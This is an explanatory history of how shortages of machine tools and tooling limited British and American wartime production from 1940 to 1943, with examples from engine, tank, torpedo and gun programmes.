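# Machine Tools, Jigs and Fixtures as the Limit on Wartime Production, 1940–1943

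## What machine tools, jigs and fixtures do, and how they can set the pace of production

A machine tool is a powered machine that cuts or forms metal, such as a lathe, milling machine, grinder or press. Factories in the United States and Britain needed machine tools for almost every weapon they made in the Second World War, because an aircraft engine, a tank gearbox or a rifle barrel starts out as rough metal and has to reach an exact size. To use a machine tool for a particular job, a factory also needs tooling, which includes the jigs, fixtures, dies, gauges and cutting tools it makes or buys for that product. Between 1940 and 1943 both machine tools and tooling were scarce, and factories that already had buildings, workers and steel had to wait for them.

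Mason Britton, a former publisher of the trade magazine *American Machinist*, worked out the American system of priorities for machine tools. In 1940 he found officials in Washington convinced that the country needed new plants but mostly unaware that the buildings would be worthless without machine tools, according to American Machinist's *1940s*, a history of the decade. The buildings were often quicker to construct than the machines. American contractors put up some wartime factories in 30 days, while the big machines that milled wing spars for British aircraft took many months to build. Lead time is the time from the decision to obtain something until it is ready for use, and machine tools and tooling had long lead times.

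### One cylinder, from forging to inspection

The Cheetah X was a British air-cooled engine that powered the Airspeed Oxford trainer. Each cylinder had a steel barrel, in which the piston ran, and an aluminium head screwed on top. Oates (1943) described in *The Cheetah X* how Armstrong Siddeley machined these cylinders. The barrel was a little over nine inches long, with fourteen cooling fins around it. Its bore, or inside diameter, was 5.25 inches, with a tolerance of plus or minus 0.0005 inch, roughly a sixth of the width of a human hair.

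Such a barrel begins as a forging. A hammer or press squeezes hot alloy steel between shaped tools called dies to form the rough outline of the barrel. On the Cheetah, machinists then cut the fins out of the solid metal, so much of the forging ended up as chips.

The forging then goes to a lathe, which spins it against a cutting tool. A fixture, a device that holds a part in a fixed position while a machine works on it, grips every forging in the same place, so the operator does not have to align each one by eye and measurement. A jig goes further and guides the tool as well. The simplest is a steel plate with hardened holes that steer a drill to the right spot. (Engineers also use the word for the frames that hold parts in position during assembly, which in aircraft work could be as big as a wing.)

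After the heavy cuts, the maker heat-treats the steel to strengthen it. Heat treatment can distort the barrel slightly, so the maker removes the last few thousandths of an inch afterwards with a grinder or a honing machine. The screw thread that joins the barrel to the head needed its own equipment. Armstrong Siddeley had a lathe adapted solely to remove the half thread at each end of the screwed portion.

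Cutting the fins on an engine cylinder could require dozens of specially made tools. Aircraft Production's *Machining Cylinder Fins* (1944) describes how engine makers either turned the fins with packs of narrow tools or ground them with banks of wheels. The cylinder barrel of the Bristol Hercules, a much larger engine, had 59 fins about an inch and a quarter deep. One set of tooling for 40 of them consisted of 78 separate tools, and a toolmaker had to grind and lap the tungsten-carbide tip of each one before a lathe could finish the cylinder.

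Gauges, the measuring devices used throughout production, show whether a part is within its permitted dimensions. For a bore like the Cheetah's, the simplest kind is a plug with one end 5.2495 inches across, which must fit into the bore, and another 5.2505 inches across, which must not. An inspector can use it without doing any arithmetic, but making the plug takes far more accuracy than making the cylinder. Inspectors checked everything again at the end of the line. Detroit Public Library's wartime photograph *Women workers inspecting cylinder barrels* shows the final inspection for a 2,000-horsepower Pratt & Whitney engine, where staff checked all dimensions and finishes. At one Ford aircraft engine plant, 3,000 of about 15,500 workers were inspectors.

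British officials grouped cutting tools, press tools, jigs, fixtures, gauges and measuring tools as "small tools", a term that understates their importance. Skilled toolmakers made and repaired them in a factory's tool room, a workshop separate from the production floor.

In return, a factory saved time and often no longer needed skilled people on the line. Penton Publishing (1943) described one large example in its trade weekly *Steel*. Consolidated Vultee, a California aircraft maker, had built a master jig for the welded steel fuselage of a training plane. It located the drills, reamers and milling cutters for eleven forged fittings. Three men had needed three and three-quarter hours for the work, or 675 man-minutes; with the jig, one operator did it in 45 minutes. That operator still had to be a fully trained mechanic. A factory making the Rolls-Royce Merlin engine reduced its need for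 skilled workers much further, because much of the skill had gone into the tooling beforehand. Oates (1942), in *Manufacturing the Rolls-Royce Merlin XX*, reported that only 4.6 per cent of its labour was skilled, and he attributed this to tooling that Rolls-Royce could refine for years because the design had seen few major changes.

### Standard machines, automatics and special product machines

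A standard machine tool can perform the same type of operation on many different products. A good machinist can use a general-purpose lathe, for example, to turn almost any round part that fits, one cut at a time. Builders made standard machines faster by narrowing the range of work each could do. A turret lathe carries several cutting tools on a revolving head, so the operator swings each into place instead of resetting the machine. The British capstan lathe is similar but lighter. An automatic lathe runs through the sequence of cuts by itself, and a multi-spindle automatic works on several pieces at once.

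The Packard company had a machine of this last sort for making marine engines, an eight-spindle Bullard that bored the cylinders and rough-turned the outside. It weighed 48,000 pounds and cost $50,000, according to the label on Detroit Public Library's *Workers operating Bullard machine for machining cylinders*, and Packard had to sink it into a pit to get enough headroom. High-output automatics like this mostly still count as standard machines, since an owner can switch them to making another product, though the switch takes time and requires a new set of complex and fairly expensive tooling.

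A special product machine tool is designed to make a single kind of product, such as gun barrels or shells. Buick used one at Melrose Park, Illinois, to finish the valve holes in cylinder heads for Pratt & Whitney engines. Sixteen motor-driven cutting heads stood along the two sides of a rectangular track. Hydraulic bars pushed eighteen fixtures round the track, each holding one casting. At every stop the spindles ran in, drilled, reamed or faced the metal, and withdrew. The bars then moved the fixtures on by one station. Bushings in the fixtures steadied the spindles, so the fixtures also served partly as jigs. Three people ran the machine, mostly by loading and unloading it. It cost about $125,000, and Penton Publishing reported that two of them had replaced 21 ordinary machines, which had been meeting a lower production schedule.

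Studebaker used a larger machine, built by Greenlee, to make cylinder heads. It was more than 175 feet long, with 50 stations and 162 tools, and held about 130 heads at a time, according to the label on Detroit Public Library's *Worker operating Greenlee machine at Studebaker plant*. Detroit Public Library's *Men and women workers assembling Pratt & Whitney engine cylinder heads* shows an ordinary line, on which each head went through 165 separate operations. According to its label, Greenlee machines then under construction would eliminate nearly all of those operations and cost almost $1.3 million each. That price is ten times Buick's figure and could be a typing error, though a Greenlee was certainly a much larger machine.

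Spending on this scale made sense only for a long run of one design. The editor of *Steel* compared such machines to luxury liners, priceless with a steady flow of passengers and "white elephants" without it. Aircraft Production's *Franklin Air-Cooled Engines* (1942) pointed out that small firms building engines for private aircraft worked in batches on ordinary equipment. A well-chosen fixture on a standard machine can also stand in for a special machine, up to a point. When Continental Motors was expanding its output of tank engines, it bored the valve tappet holes in the crankcases on a standard boring mill with a hand-turned fixture. In *Tank Engines (M4 Sherman) Made on Converted Equipment*, Rogan (1942), the Continental vice-president in charge of the work, called the production satisfactory for that intermediate stage.

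### Why one machine rarely replaces another

A shortage of machine tools is harder to fix than a shortage of welders or floor space. A manager can train welders or take over a carpet mill, but a factory needs particular types of machine tools in proportions that depend on the product. Spare drilling machines cannot make up for a lack of grinders. The British list of standard machines had more than twenty main groups, such as turning, boring, drilling and milling, and each group contained many types that differed in size and in the exact operation they could do.

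Gun production required both special and standard machines. The barrel needed several kinds of special machine, for boring, turning and rifling, while the breech, mounting and carriage were made mainly on standard ones. On average, special machines made up about a fifth of the total. The other four-fifths were hard to find because most were of types that everyone else wanted. Makers of fuzes, 20-millimetre shells and aircraft engines, for example, all needed automatics and centreless grinders (which grind round parts without holding them between centres). Each programme needed specific machines, but all the programmes relied on the same few builders.

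When a factory switches from one weapon to another, it can usually keep the same people and building, with some retraining and rearrangement, but it may have to replace almost all its machine tools. Ford probably knew as much about mass production as any company, yet when it set up to make Pratt & Whitney engines at its Rouge plant, its existing tools covered only about a tenth of what the job required. Factories that went on making engines could need new tools too. A large part of Britain's spending on machine tools for aircraft engines paid for new types of engine and major modifications of old ones, so demand persisted in factories where neither the building nor the workforce was growing. Labour shortages could raise demand further, because factories short of workers had good reason to order machines that needed fewer of them.

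### The scarcest machine sets the rate

If a factory has *n* machines of one kind, each running *h* hours a month, and every engine needs *t* hours on that kind of machine, those machines can serve *n* × *h* ÷ *t* engines a month. Every engine has to pass through every kind of machine, so the kind that can serve the fewest engines sets the factory's output.

A hypothetical factory plans to build 500 engines a month on 1,000 machines of ten kinds, with just enough of each. So far, 950 of the machines have arrived.

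| Kind of machine | Planned | Arrived | Engines a month they can serve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose lathes | 180 | 180 | 500 |
| Turret lathes | 160 | 160 | 500 |
| Automatic lathes | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Milling machines | 150 | 150 | 500 |
| Drilling machines | 160 | 160 | 500 |
| Boring machines | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| Cylindrical grinders | 70 | 70 | 500 |
| Surface grinders | 40 | 40 | 500 |
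| Broaching machines | 40 | 38 | 475 |
| Gear grinders | 50 | 2 | 20 |

The factory has 95 per cent of its machines but can build only 20 engines a month, 4 per cent of the plan. If the 50 missing machines were spread evenly over the ten kinds, it could build about 475.

The gear grinders here are the pacing item, the input whose late arrival sets the date or rate of output, so that more of the other inputs does not help. Delivering the two missing broaching machines would not increase output, but each additional gear grinder would add ten engines a month until 48 were in place. The broaching machines would then become the pacing item, limiting output to 475 engines a month. Tooling can limit output in the same way, because a gear grinder cannot produce anything without its fixture and grinding wheels.

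The example is deliberately harsh because it gives the factory no way around the shortage. A real factory would run its two gear grinders day and night, which would raise output from 20 engines to 60 if the plan had assumed a single shift. It might also buy gears from another firm, or it could adapt some of its many idle machines. Suppose a toolmaker builds a fixture that lets the surface grinders do the gears at a fifth of the proper speed. The surface grinders must still do their own work on every engine, but output is so low that they have nearly all their time to spare. Total output therefore rises from 20 engines to about 86, provided the gears pass inspection. So even narrow substitution is useful, and a good toolmaker's time can be very valuable.

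British planners used the term "balancing plant" for machines added to an existing production line to remove a shortage at one stage. The Admiralty, which ran naval production, expanded torpedo output through 36 major schemes between 1940 and early 1942, and 20 of these were for balancing plant rather than complete new production units.

The total number of machines delivered is therefore weak evidence of how close a factory or a country is to full production. The totals also mislead because they count a bench grinder and a Bullard as one machine each, and a large part of what the British army's suppliers asked for from 1942 onwards was cheap bench equipment for army repair workshops.

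### From rearmament to the peak of 1942

*British War Production*, the official history (Postan, 1952), dates Britain's early rearmament from 1934 to 1938. The strain on machine tools began in 1936, when the three armed services estimated that they would need at least £11 million worth over about two and a half years. The whole British industry had produced £6.5 million worth in 1935 and exported about a third of its output. The government wanted to keep those exports, so it let in more foreign machines. Imports rose from under 8,000 tons in 1935 to about 20,000 in 1936, with much of the supply coming from the United States and Germany.

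Britain and France also ordered finished aircraft from American companies. In 1938 Britain ordered up to 250 Hudson bombers from Lockheed, whose annual revenue was a small fraction of the contract's value. By 1940 the two countries had ordered more than 6,000 American planes. They also put $72 million into American aircraft factories, which probably brought the later expansion forward by about a year.

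Britain set up the Ministry of Supply in the summer of 1939 to equip the army. The Machine Tool Control, established the same year, directed the production, allocation and use of machine tools and small tools. In May 1940, with Germany overrunning western Europe, the new Churchill government created a separate Ministry of Aircraft Production under the newspaper owner Lord Beaverbrook. The two ministries and the Admiralty competed for machine tools for most of the war.

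On 16 May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year, when American industry had built fewer than 6,000 in 1939. He revived the National Defense Advisory Commission, Britton's employer, to oversee production. That August the government formed the Defense Plant Corporation, which paid for factories and machine tools and leased them to private companies. The Office of Production Management took over central direction of defence production in January 1941. Its work extended well beyond machine tools, and by October it was studying how to finance and allocate a ten-million-ton expansion of steelmaking (Penton Publishing, 1941).

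Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. Roosevelt raised the aircraft targets to 60,000 for 1942 and 125,000 for 1943. In January 1942 he replaced the Office of Production Management with the War Production Board, under Donald Nelson, a former Sears, Roebuck executive. The car companies built their last passenger cars on 10 February.

Machine tool output peaked in both Britain and the United States in 1942. British builders made over 200,000 tons that year, up from less than 50,000 in 1935. American builders produced more machine tools from 1940 to 1943 than in the previous four decades, according to American Machinist. American aircraft production kept rising until 1944, when it peaked at more than 96,000 planes.

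## How machine tool shortages delayed engines, tanks and guns

American arms makers were short of machine tools before the United States had its own large rearmament programme. In the autumn of 1939, a few weeks into the European war, aircraft firms and other war industries already could not get the tools they needed, according to *Bottlenecks*, a survey of American industry in Time magazine. A specialised machine could take up to two years to build. Most of the builders were small family firms with little capital to expand, and their customers had little modern equipment to fall back on. Warner & Swasey, a Cleveland toolmaker, had surveyed 120,864 machine tools at 251 companies and found that two-thirds dated from before 1928.

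Machine tool builders more than doubled their sales during 1940, to over $400 million, but orders came in faster than they could fill them. At the end of the year they had about a year's work on their books even at full capacity, according to Time's *1940, The First Year of War Economy*. As they expanded, they delivered $840 million worth of machines in 1941, according to Time's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools*, so they could have cleared the old orders in perhaps six to eight months. But urgent orders took priority, which made other customers wait longer, and new orders kept arriving. Early in 1942 the War Production Board asked for $166 million worth a month, when the builders had only just reached $100 million.

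### Which American factories fell behind

*The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, has the fullest list of the firms affected. In the spring of 1941 Curtiss-Wright, Ford, Allison and Continental Motors were late with engines because they lacked machine tools. At other times, shortages also delayed production at Pratt & Whitney, Packard, Lockheed, Douglas, North American, Republic and several more firms. Martin's new bomber plant at Omaha was supposed to have all its machine tools by 1 January 1942, but it had only half of them on that date. Boeing and its partner Vega had trouble producing B-17s in 1942 because they too were short of machine tools. Late tools were still holding up Bell's B-29 plant at Marietta, Georgia, in 1943, although other problems mattered more there.

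Some of these firms had all the machine tools they needed but depended on subcontractors that did not. A subcontractor without the right grinder delivered its parts late, and the engine or airframe sat unfinished until they arrived.

The official historians concluded that nobody could express in statistics how much the shortages delayed production. Most of the evidence consists of manufacturers explaining why they were late, and a manufacturer would sooner blame its suppliers than its own management. Time called the machine tool industry the aircraft makers' "best alibi". The figure for Omaha is better evidence because it compares the number of machines delivered with the number planned, but the effect on output depended on which half of the machines had arrived.

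Nearly every major aircraft manufacturer blamed delays on machine tool shortages at some point between 1940 and 1943, but engine makers did so most often. This pattern makes the complaints believable, because engines needed far more machining than airframes did. If the shortages had been only an excuse, airframe makers could have used it just as freely.

### Ford's engine plant

Ford's aircraft engine plant at Dearborn, Michigan, is an example of how engine production was delayed. In June 1940 Henry Ford refused to make the Rolls-Royce Merlin because some of the engines would have gone to Britain. William Knudsen, the former head of General Motors who was directing industrial production for the National Defense Advisory Commission, gave the Merlin work to Packard instead. In September the commission persuaded Ford to build a new plant for Pratt & Whitney engines, according to the chapter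 "Expansion of Aircraft Production" in *The Army Air Forces in World War II*.

Ford's production chief, Charles Sorensen, visited Pratt & Whitney's Connecticut factory in August and broke ground in Dearborn before he had a contract. The $122 million contract followed in about November. Ford had an advantage over most firms because its own shops could make some of the machine tools that Pratt & Whitney had to buy. Even so, Time reported that the plant would hardly be in production before August 1941 and could make at most 4,500 engines by the middle of 1942.

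That forecast was about right for the start of production. Ford finished the plant in eleven months. When reporters toured it in September 1941, a year after the agreement, it was making one engine a day, and Time expected 300 a month by the end of the year. Yet the air force historians listed Ford as one of the four firms late with engines in the spring of 1941. Presumably the official delivery schedule was tighter than Ford's staff in Dearborn thought realistic, which is a reason to be careful with the word "late" in all of these accounts.

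Since few of Ford's existing tools suited the work, the new plant needed almost a complete set. By March 1942, machine tools were no longer its main problem. That month Robert Lovett, the War Department official responsible for the air forces, told Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins that Ford could double its daily output of engines if it could get the aluminium. Lovett was lobbying for aluminium, so he may have overstated the possible increase, but he would hardly have chosen Ford as his example if half the machines had still been missing. The plant then grew well beyond its original plan, and by August 1944 it was assembling more than 2,400 engines a month, according to *Pratt & Whitney Aircraft Engine Components, August 1943*, a note on a wartime photograph by The Henry Ford museum.

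On average, other new American aircraft engine plants took about 23 months from the start of construction to full operation. Converting an existing car-engine factory took about as long because, according to the air force historians, building the special machinery took about as long as building a new plant. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that machinery determined when engine plants reached full operation, since a converted factory already had its walls, its power supply and much of its workforce. For war plants in general, conversion was usually quicker than new construction. The engine averages rest on few cases, because the air forces sponsored only eight engine plants.

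The same figures also suggest that machine tool shortages were not the only cause of delay. New plants for assembling complete aircraft took 31 months on average, eight months longer than engine plants, although an airframe needs much less machining. Experts had expected engine plants to take longer. Aircraft assembly required enormous jigs, accurate drawings and managers who could coordinate thousands of parts, and a plant could still lack these after receiving every lathe it had ordered.

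### Tanks and trucks

Chrysler's tank arsenal outside Detroit followed almost the same timetable as Ford's engine plant. The army signed the contract on 15 August 1940. Within two weeks it replaced the M2A1 tank it had ordered with the M3, a more heavily armed tank that its engineers had not yet designed. Chrysler completed a pilot M3 in April 1941 and began quantity production that summer, about a year after signing.

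It is hard to say how much of that year was due to machine tool shortages. In the first few months, the unfinished design was at least as likely to have been the limit, because toolmakers cannot make a fixture for a casting until its drawing is final. Tanks also competed indirectly with aircraft for machine tools. The M3 used an aircraft-type radial engine, and Continental Motors, which made tank engines, was among the engine firms behind schedule in the spring of 1941. Some of that delay may have been in its aircraft engines, which needed much the same machines.

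Car makers could build trucks on their existing production lines, but most other munitions had to wait for new factories. Vehicles and parts made up more than 70 per cent of the car industry's munitions output in 1940 and more than 56 per cent in 1941. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) found the same difference between vehicles and other munitions when it tested monthly American production figures for sudden changes in growth rate. Aircraft, ships, guns and ammunition all began growing much faster in January 1942. Combat and motor vehicles showed no such break, and Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest this was because the army could take trucks straight off civilian lines.

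### Why British engine makers needed so many machines

In Britain, aircraft engines created more demand for machine tools than any other war product. A factory meant to provide 400 engines (presumably 400 a month) needed about £3 million worth of initial machine tools, roughly a quarter of the three armed services' total 1936 estimate. By 1944 the government had spent at least £60 million on plant for engine production. It would have spent more if engine factories had not run more shifts than airframe factories.

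Many of the machines had to come from America. Between the wars, British car makers had relied on American machine tools for fast, repetitive work, and British machine tool builders had never supplied the full range. Engine makers adopted the same preference and often asked for American machines even when a British one would have done. The new factories making Bristol's air-cooled engines were encouraged to use American special machines wherever possible. Rolls-Royce mainly needed high-output standard machines, which were just as scarce.

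The Ministry of Aircraft Production received more than 10,000 machine tools from the United States for 1940, including a good share of those France had ordered before its defeat. The ministry still ended the year with a large deficit, and its supply board judged that the shortage was limiting many of its production schemes. By August 1941 about 7,000 machines were overdue, equal to between two and three months' supply, since the ministry's factories received about 32,000 in 1941. The ministry had substantially reduced the arrears by December, when a new heavy bomber programme raised its requirements again. For 1942 it wanted 16,612 machines for engines, propellers and their accessories alone.

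Not everyone accepted that the shortage was real. As Minister of Aircraft Production, Lord Beaverbrook had fought for every machine tool he could get. By December 1941 he was Minister of Supply, competing for the same machines, and he told his colleagues, "No more machine tools are needed." He pointed out that some of the tools already delivered to aircraft factories were lying unused and had not even been unpacked.

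Unopened crates of machine tools may have meant that the aircraft ministry had ordered too much, but they could also mean that a factory had received its lathes and was still waiting for its grinders. The ministry argued that it had based its figures on a realistic amount of double-shift working. Ministers eventually agreed to check its requests more closely without letting any limit on machine tools endanger the aircraft programme. Neither the overdue orders nor the crates show how many engines Britain lost.

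### Torpedoes and Oerlikon guns

Two British Admiralty programmes come closer to a controlled comparison. Both urgently needed machine tools in 1940 and 1941, but their outcomes were very different.

The Admiralty approved five successive expansions of torpedo production between 1940 and March 1942. Together they required more than 4,000 machine tools, mostly lathes, milling machines, capstans, drills, grinders and automatics, with a smaller number designed specially for torpedoes. Firms new to torpedo work designed some of these special machines. The Admiralty allowed at least twelve months for each expansion, and the machines had arrived by the date scheduled for maximum production. From September 1941 torpedo output stayed very close to the plan.

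The navy wanted the Oerlikon, a Swiss-designed 20-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, for warships and merchant ships. In March 1941 the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister responsible for the navy, told his colleagues that he had fewer than 100 and needed 10,000 as a start. British factories were then making six a month. He hoped for 300 a month under the existing plan and 600 after a further expansion. To do this, he asked for 40 machine tools a week for ten weeks and then 100 a week for another twelve, a total of 1,600 in 22 weeks.

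He did not get them nearly that quickly. The Admiralty had to cut back the third expansion of 1941, and even the machine tools for the reduced expansion had not all arrived by the end of 1942.

The navy's gun programme failed to get 1,600 machines while its torpedo programme got more than 4,000, largely because many of the machines for the Oerlikon gun were special product machines that only American builders could supply, and other buyers wanted the same ones. The army and the air force had their own 20-millimetre gun programmes, and American firms making guns for Britain also needed the machines. General Motors very probably did too, as by September 1941 it had an order for 18,000 Oerlikons from the US Navy.

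The torpedo and Oerlikon programmes differed in too many ways to show whether planning a year ahead saved the torpedo. The torpedo makers had longer notice, but they also needed less specialised machines, faced fewer rivals and started from working production lines. Over half of their major schemes were for balancing plant. The Oerlikon makers included firms that had never made the gun before. If the First Lord had asked for his machines in March 1940, he would probably have had more guns in 1942, though American builders could still have made only a limited number of special machines.

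In late 1942 a third Admiralty programme began re-equipping British shipyards and marine engine works, with an initial list of 1,170 machine tools. Within a few weeks the navy had secured early delivery dates for nearly 500, and 580 had arrived by May 1943, about six months after the start. Nobody had planned the programme a year in advance, but most of the machines were standard British types, and British output was at its peak. The yards waited longer for special shipyard machines, such as hydraulic presses and riveting machines, and for heavy machines that few firms built. The type of machine therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as notice, although machine tools in general were also easier to get by then than in 1941.

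The torpedo programme shows that a buyer could get thousands of machines on time in the worst years of the shortage. It probably also set back other producers, since a lathe sent to a torpedo factory could not go to an engine or gun factory.

### Late contracts, changing plans and scarce toolmakers

American production in 1941 would have been disappointing even with plenty of machine tools, because many of the orders went out late. On 28 June 1940 Congress lowered the permitted profit on aircraft contracts from 12 to 8 per cent, and the manufacturers refused to sign. They also wanted to write off new factories against tax over five years instead of sixteen to twenty, in case the emergency ended and left them with empty buildings. Seven weeks after Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 aircraft, the War Department had signed contracts for 33. Congress did not settle the dispute until October.

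The stoppage directly caused a delay of about three months, and it could delay machine tool deliveries by longer than that, because the builders' backlog grew through 1940 and a firm that ordered in October joined a longer queue than one that ordered in July. War Department officials evidently saw the danger. On 15 August they authorised manufacturers to start buying jigs, dies, fixtures, tools and materials before the contracts were ready. Together, these items cost more than the new buildings. The delays from late finance and scarce machine tools therefore partly overlapped, and the months lost cannot be divided cleanly between them.

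The targets also kept changing. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the Air Corps raised its goal for combat aircraft from 2,726 to 7,378 in June 1940 alone, then had to lower it, partly because Knudsen had warned that 50,000 planes would take two and a half years. Larger bomber programmes followed that autumn, in May 1941 and in September 1941. The government did not sign contracts for the first four new bomber assembly plants until February and March 1941. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, none of the new plants authorised since June 1940 to build combat aircraft had produced one, which was to be expected, since the average time from the start of construction to the first acceptable aircraft was 18 months.

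Designs also changed after production had started. Chrysler had to absorb more than 6,000 design changes to the Cyclone aircraft engines it made during the war. Some needed only a new drawing, but others required a new fixture or a different machine.

About five million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941, according to Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (1996), so a general shortage of workers is easy to reject as an explanation for the delays in this period. Toolmakers, however, were scarce, and a firm could not train one in a few weeks. Tooling departments in aircraft companies already worked 50 to 60 hours a week, according to *Operating Control Techniques*, an account of how such departments scheduled their work. More overtime or hiring could therefore do little to relieve an overload. Managers were also scarce, as the five leading American airframe companies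 grew from an average of 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 to over 100,000 each five years later.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue more broadly that munitions were slow to arrive simply because factories take time to build, and that better planning could not have made much difference. The timing is consistent with this explanation. Factories ordered in the second half of 1940 that needed around two years would have begun to produce in quantity during 1942, and total munitions output did start rising much faster in January of that year. However, that was also the month after Pearl Harbor, when the government put factory construction on a 24-hour schedule and ordered an end to car production, so the timing alone cannot confirm their explanation.

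The two economists also leave open why the factories took so long. Part of the time it took to build an engine plant was spent waiting for machine tools, first while the order was in the queue and then while the builder made the machine. More machine-tool builders, or fewer competing orders, would have shortened the queue but done much less to shorten the time needed to make each machine, which might have been over a year for the most specialised types. The backlog of late 1940 suggests that the queue was the larger part of the wait for ordinary lathes and milling machines. For special machines such as those in an engine plant, the economists may well be right that much of the delay was unavoidable once the order had been placed.

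Machine tool shortages appear to have been the main limit on production of aircraft engines in 1940 and 1941, and of British 20-millimetre guns for longer. The evidence that they limited American airframes is weaker, because early in 1941 the Air Corps was blaming late deliveries of the B-17E, the B-24D and the P-40D on shortages of aluminium alloy tubes and forgings.

### When materials and labour became the tighter limits

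By February 1942 the American government had ordered more than the country could make, however many machine tools it had. The War Production Board's new planning committee estimated at its first meeting that the United States could produce $40 billion worth of munitions and war construction that year, but the schedules added up to $47 billion, according to the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946). Donald Nelson, the board's chairman, asked the committee to check whether enough raw materials were coming through for 60,000 aircraft.

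Lovett's message about Ford came the following month. Other plants took longer to reach that position, but the American aircraft industry was largely tooled up by the end of 1942. The air force history is slightly inconsistent about the date. It reports that surpluses of machine tools began to appear in 1942 and were substantial by the middle of 1943, but also that at the end of 1942 the industry as a whole still lacked some of the tools and materials it needed to meet its targets. Both could easily be true if the surplus machines were not the types still missing.

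Aluminium then became one of the main limits on aircraft production until about the summer of 1943, though this was disputed. In March 1943 Charles E. Wilson, who chaired the Aircraft Production Board, blamed the current delays mainly on poor management. War Production Board officials accused aircraft companies of hoarding metal and ordering it at the wrong times, while the air forces insisted that the metal was short. The dispute mattered much less by the second half of the year. Landon-Lane and Rockoff show that American production of copper peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel in March 1944, and that each then fell because customers were ordering less.

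The aluminium shortage was partly a shortage of machinery. Even when there was enough raw metal, aircraft makers could run short of the forms they used, such as forgings, extrusions and high-strength sheet, which took presses and rolling mills to make. Britain had the same problem. More than half of its wartime demand for plant to fabricate light alloys came with the heavy bomber programme of late 1941 and after. This equipment was so hard to obtain that the Machine Tool Control took responsibility for it, although most of the firms that made it were outside the machine tool industry.

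Labour never clearly became the overall limit on production in the United States. The air forces began to worry about a general labour shortage in the second half of 1943, when the aircraft industry and its suppliers employed about 2.1 million people, up from perhaps 100,000 at the start of 1940. The shortage turned out much milder than they expected, partly because new production methods let factories hire people with no experience, though skilled workers remained hard to find and keep. In 1944 the government began cutting aircraft programmes because it needed fewer planes than the factories could build.

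Britain, with a much smaller population and a large part of it already in the armed forces, ran out of workers earlier. From the end of 1942 the War Cabinet cut the production departments' requests for labour because it could not meet them all. Machine tools became easier to get at about the same time, as British output peaked and factories that had finished their contracts released machines for others. There is less evidence of a separate period when materials were the main limit.

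In 1943 and 1944 labour was often the most serious shortage in British aircraft production, but a shortage of machine tools also limited output. Many factories making propellers, undercarriages and even engines could have improved their output considerably if certain machines on order had arrived.

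## How machine tool builders raised their output

In 1943 factories were still waiting for machine tools, which came from a small industry that did much of its work by hand. Building one took six to twelve months, according to the Senate Select Committee on Small Business' *Machine-Tool Shortages* (1952), a report on a later shortage. Yet between 1939 and 1942 the value of American shipments rose more than sevenfold, and the number of machines built in Britain rose to more than two and a half times its 1939 level. Builders achieved most of this growth by adding workers, extending hours and using other firms' workshops. British official counts show that builders there added surprisingly few machines to their own factories.

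### From drawing to test cut

Builders already had drawings for standard machines, but they had to design a special product machine around the part the customer wanted to make. In 1951 engineers at the Cincinnati Milling Machine company, the largest American builder, were working from a book that described a new bomber's landing gear, and had to invent a machine to make it. Time's *The Key to Rearmament* reported that such machines took months to design and months more to build.

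The heaviest parts were usually iron castings. For the bed of a lathe, the long base that carries everything else, a patternmaker made a wooden copy slightly larger than the finished bed, because iron shrinks as it cools. Foundry workers packed sand around the copy, lifted the copy out and poured molten iron into the space.

The thin sections of a new casting cooled before the thick ones, which left the iron under strain, and the bed could slowly bend after a machinist had cut it straight. Surplus Record (1925), a trade paper for used machinery, reported that careful builders cooled their castings slowly, planed them roughly and left them outdoors for a year or more before finishing them. The paper was promoting old machines, so it had a reason to criticize new ones with "green" castings, but the problem was real. Heating a casting in a furnace and cooling it slowly could relieve much of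 the strain in a few days. If builders could finish a whole machine in six to twelve months, they either no longer weathered each casting for a year or kept a stock of seasoned ones, which would have run out quickly once orders multiplied.

A planing machine with a slightly curved bed cuts slightly curved beds, so a builder could not get a very accurate machine just by making its parts on another machine of the same quality. Workers therefore corrected the bed's sliding surfaces by hand. They spread a thin film of blue dye on a flat reference plate and rubbed the plate against the bed, which left dye on the high spots. They shaved those spots with a hand scraper and repeated the test until the dye spread evenly.

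The reference plates were themselves hand-scraped iron or steel, and during the war they became nearly impossible to buy. One machinist asked a sculptor at a monument company for a "very flat tombstone" to use instead. The sculptor supplied it, other toolmakers asked for the same, and he started a company to make granite plates, according to American Machinist.

Fitters then mounted the spindle, gears, bearings and motors, and adjusted each machine until its moving parts lined up. One missing component could hold up all this work. A New England builder complained in 1951 about machines standing complete on his floor "except for a lousy little electric starter", taking up space he needed for the next ones. Finally, builders ran each machine, cut test pieces and measured them.

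Mass production would have shortened several of these steps, but few builders sold enough of any one model to justify it. Even in wartime, only one or two British firms managed a limited form of it, for very few types. According to Time, standard milling machines in America were still "virtually handmade" in 1951.

### Why builders hesitated to expand

In 1940 Time counted some 800 American machine tool builders, few of them big enough to have a listed stock. Another Time report that year described the industry's "wholesome fear of overexpansion". Builders such as Monarch and Sundstrand were telling customers they might wait a year or more, and delays that long would have been a good reason to build another factory in most industries.

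Demand for machine tools swings much more than demand for the goods they make. Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 machines that each last 20 years, so it replaces about 50 a year. If it expects to make 5 per cent more goods next year, it needs another 50, which doubles its orders. If it expects to make 5 per cent less, it can buy none that year, because it doesn't need to replace the 50 that wear out.

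Real swings were nearly as large. American shipments fell by 60 per cent from 1907 to 1908, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Machine Tool Shipments Index for United States*. British output fell by about a third between 1930 and 1933, then more than doubled in two years. Many long-established British firms had left the industry after the boom that followed the First World War.

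A war boom was especially dangerous for machine tool builders because the machines would outlast it. Early in 1942, Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?* pointed out that American builders were about to do ten normal years' work in one, and might then have little to do until 1954. It estimated that weapons made with 1942's machine tools would not reach the fighting until late 1943 or 1944. A builder who started a new factory in 1942 might therefore have opened it just as the orders stopped.

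### American shipments from 1939 to 1943

The values below are in the dollars of each year, so they include price rises.

| Year | American shipments ($ million) | Multiple of 1939 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1939 | 200 | 1 |
| 1940 | 400–450 | 2–2.3 |
| 1941 | 775–840 | 3.9–4.2 |
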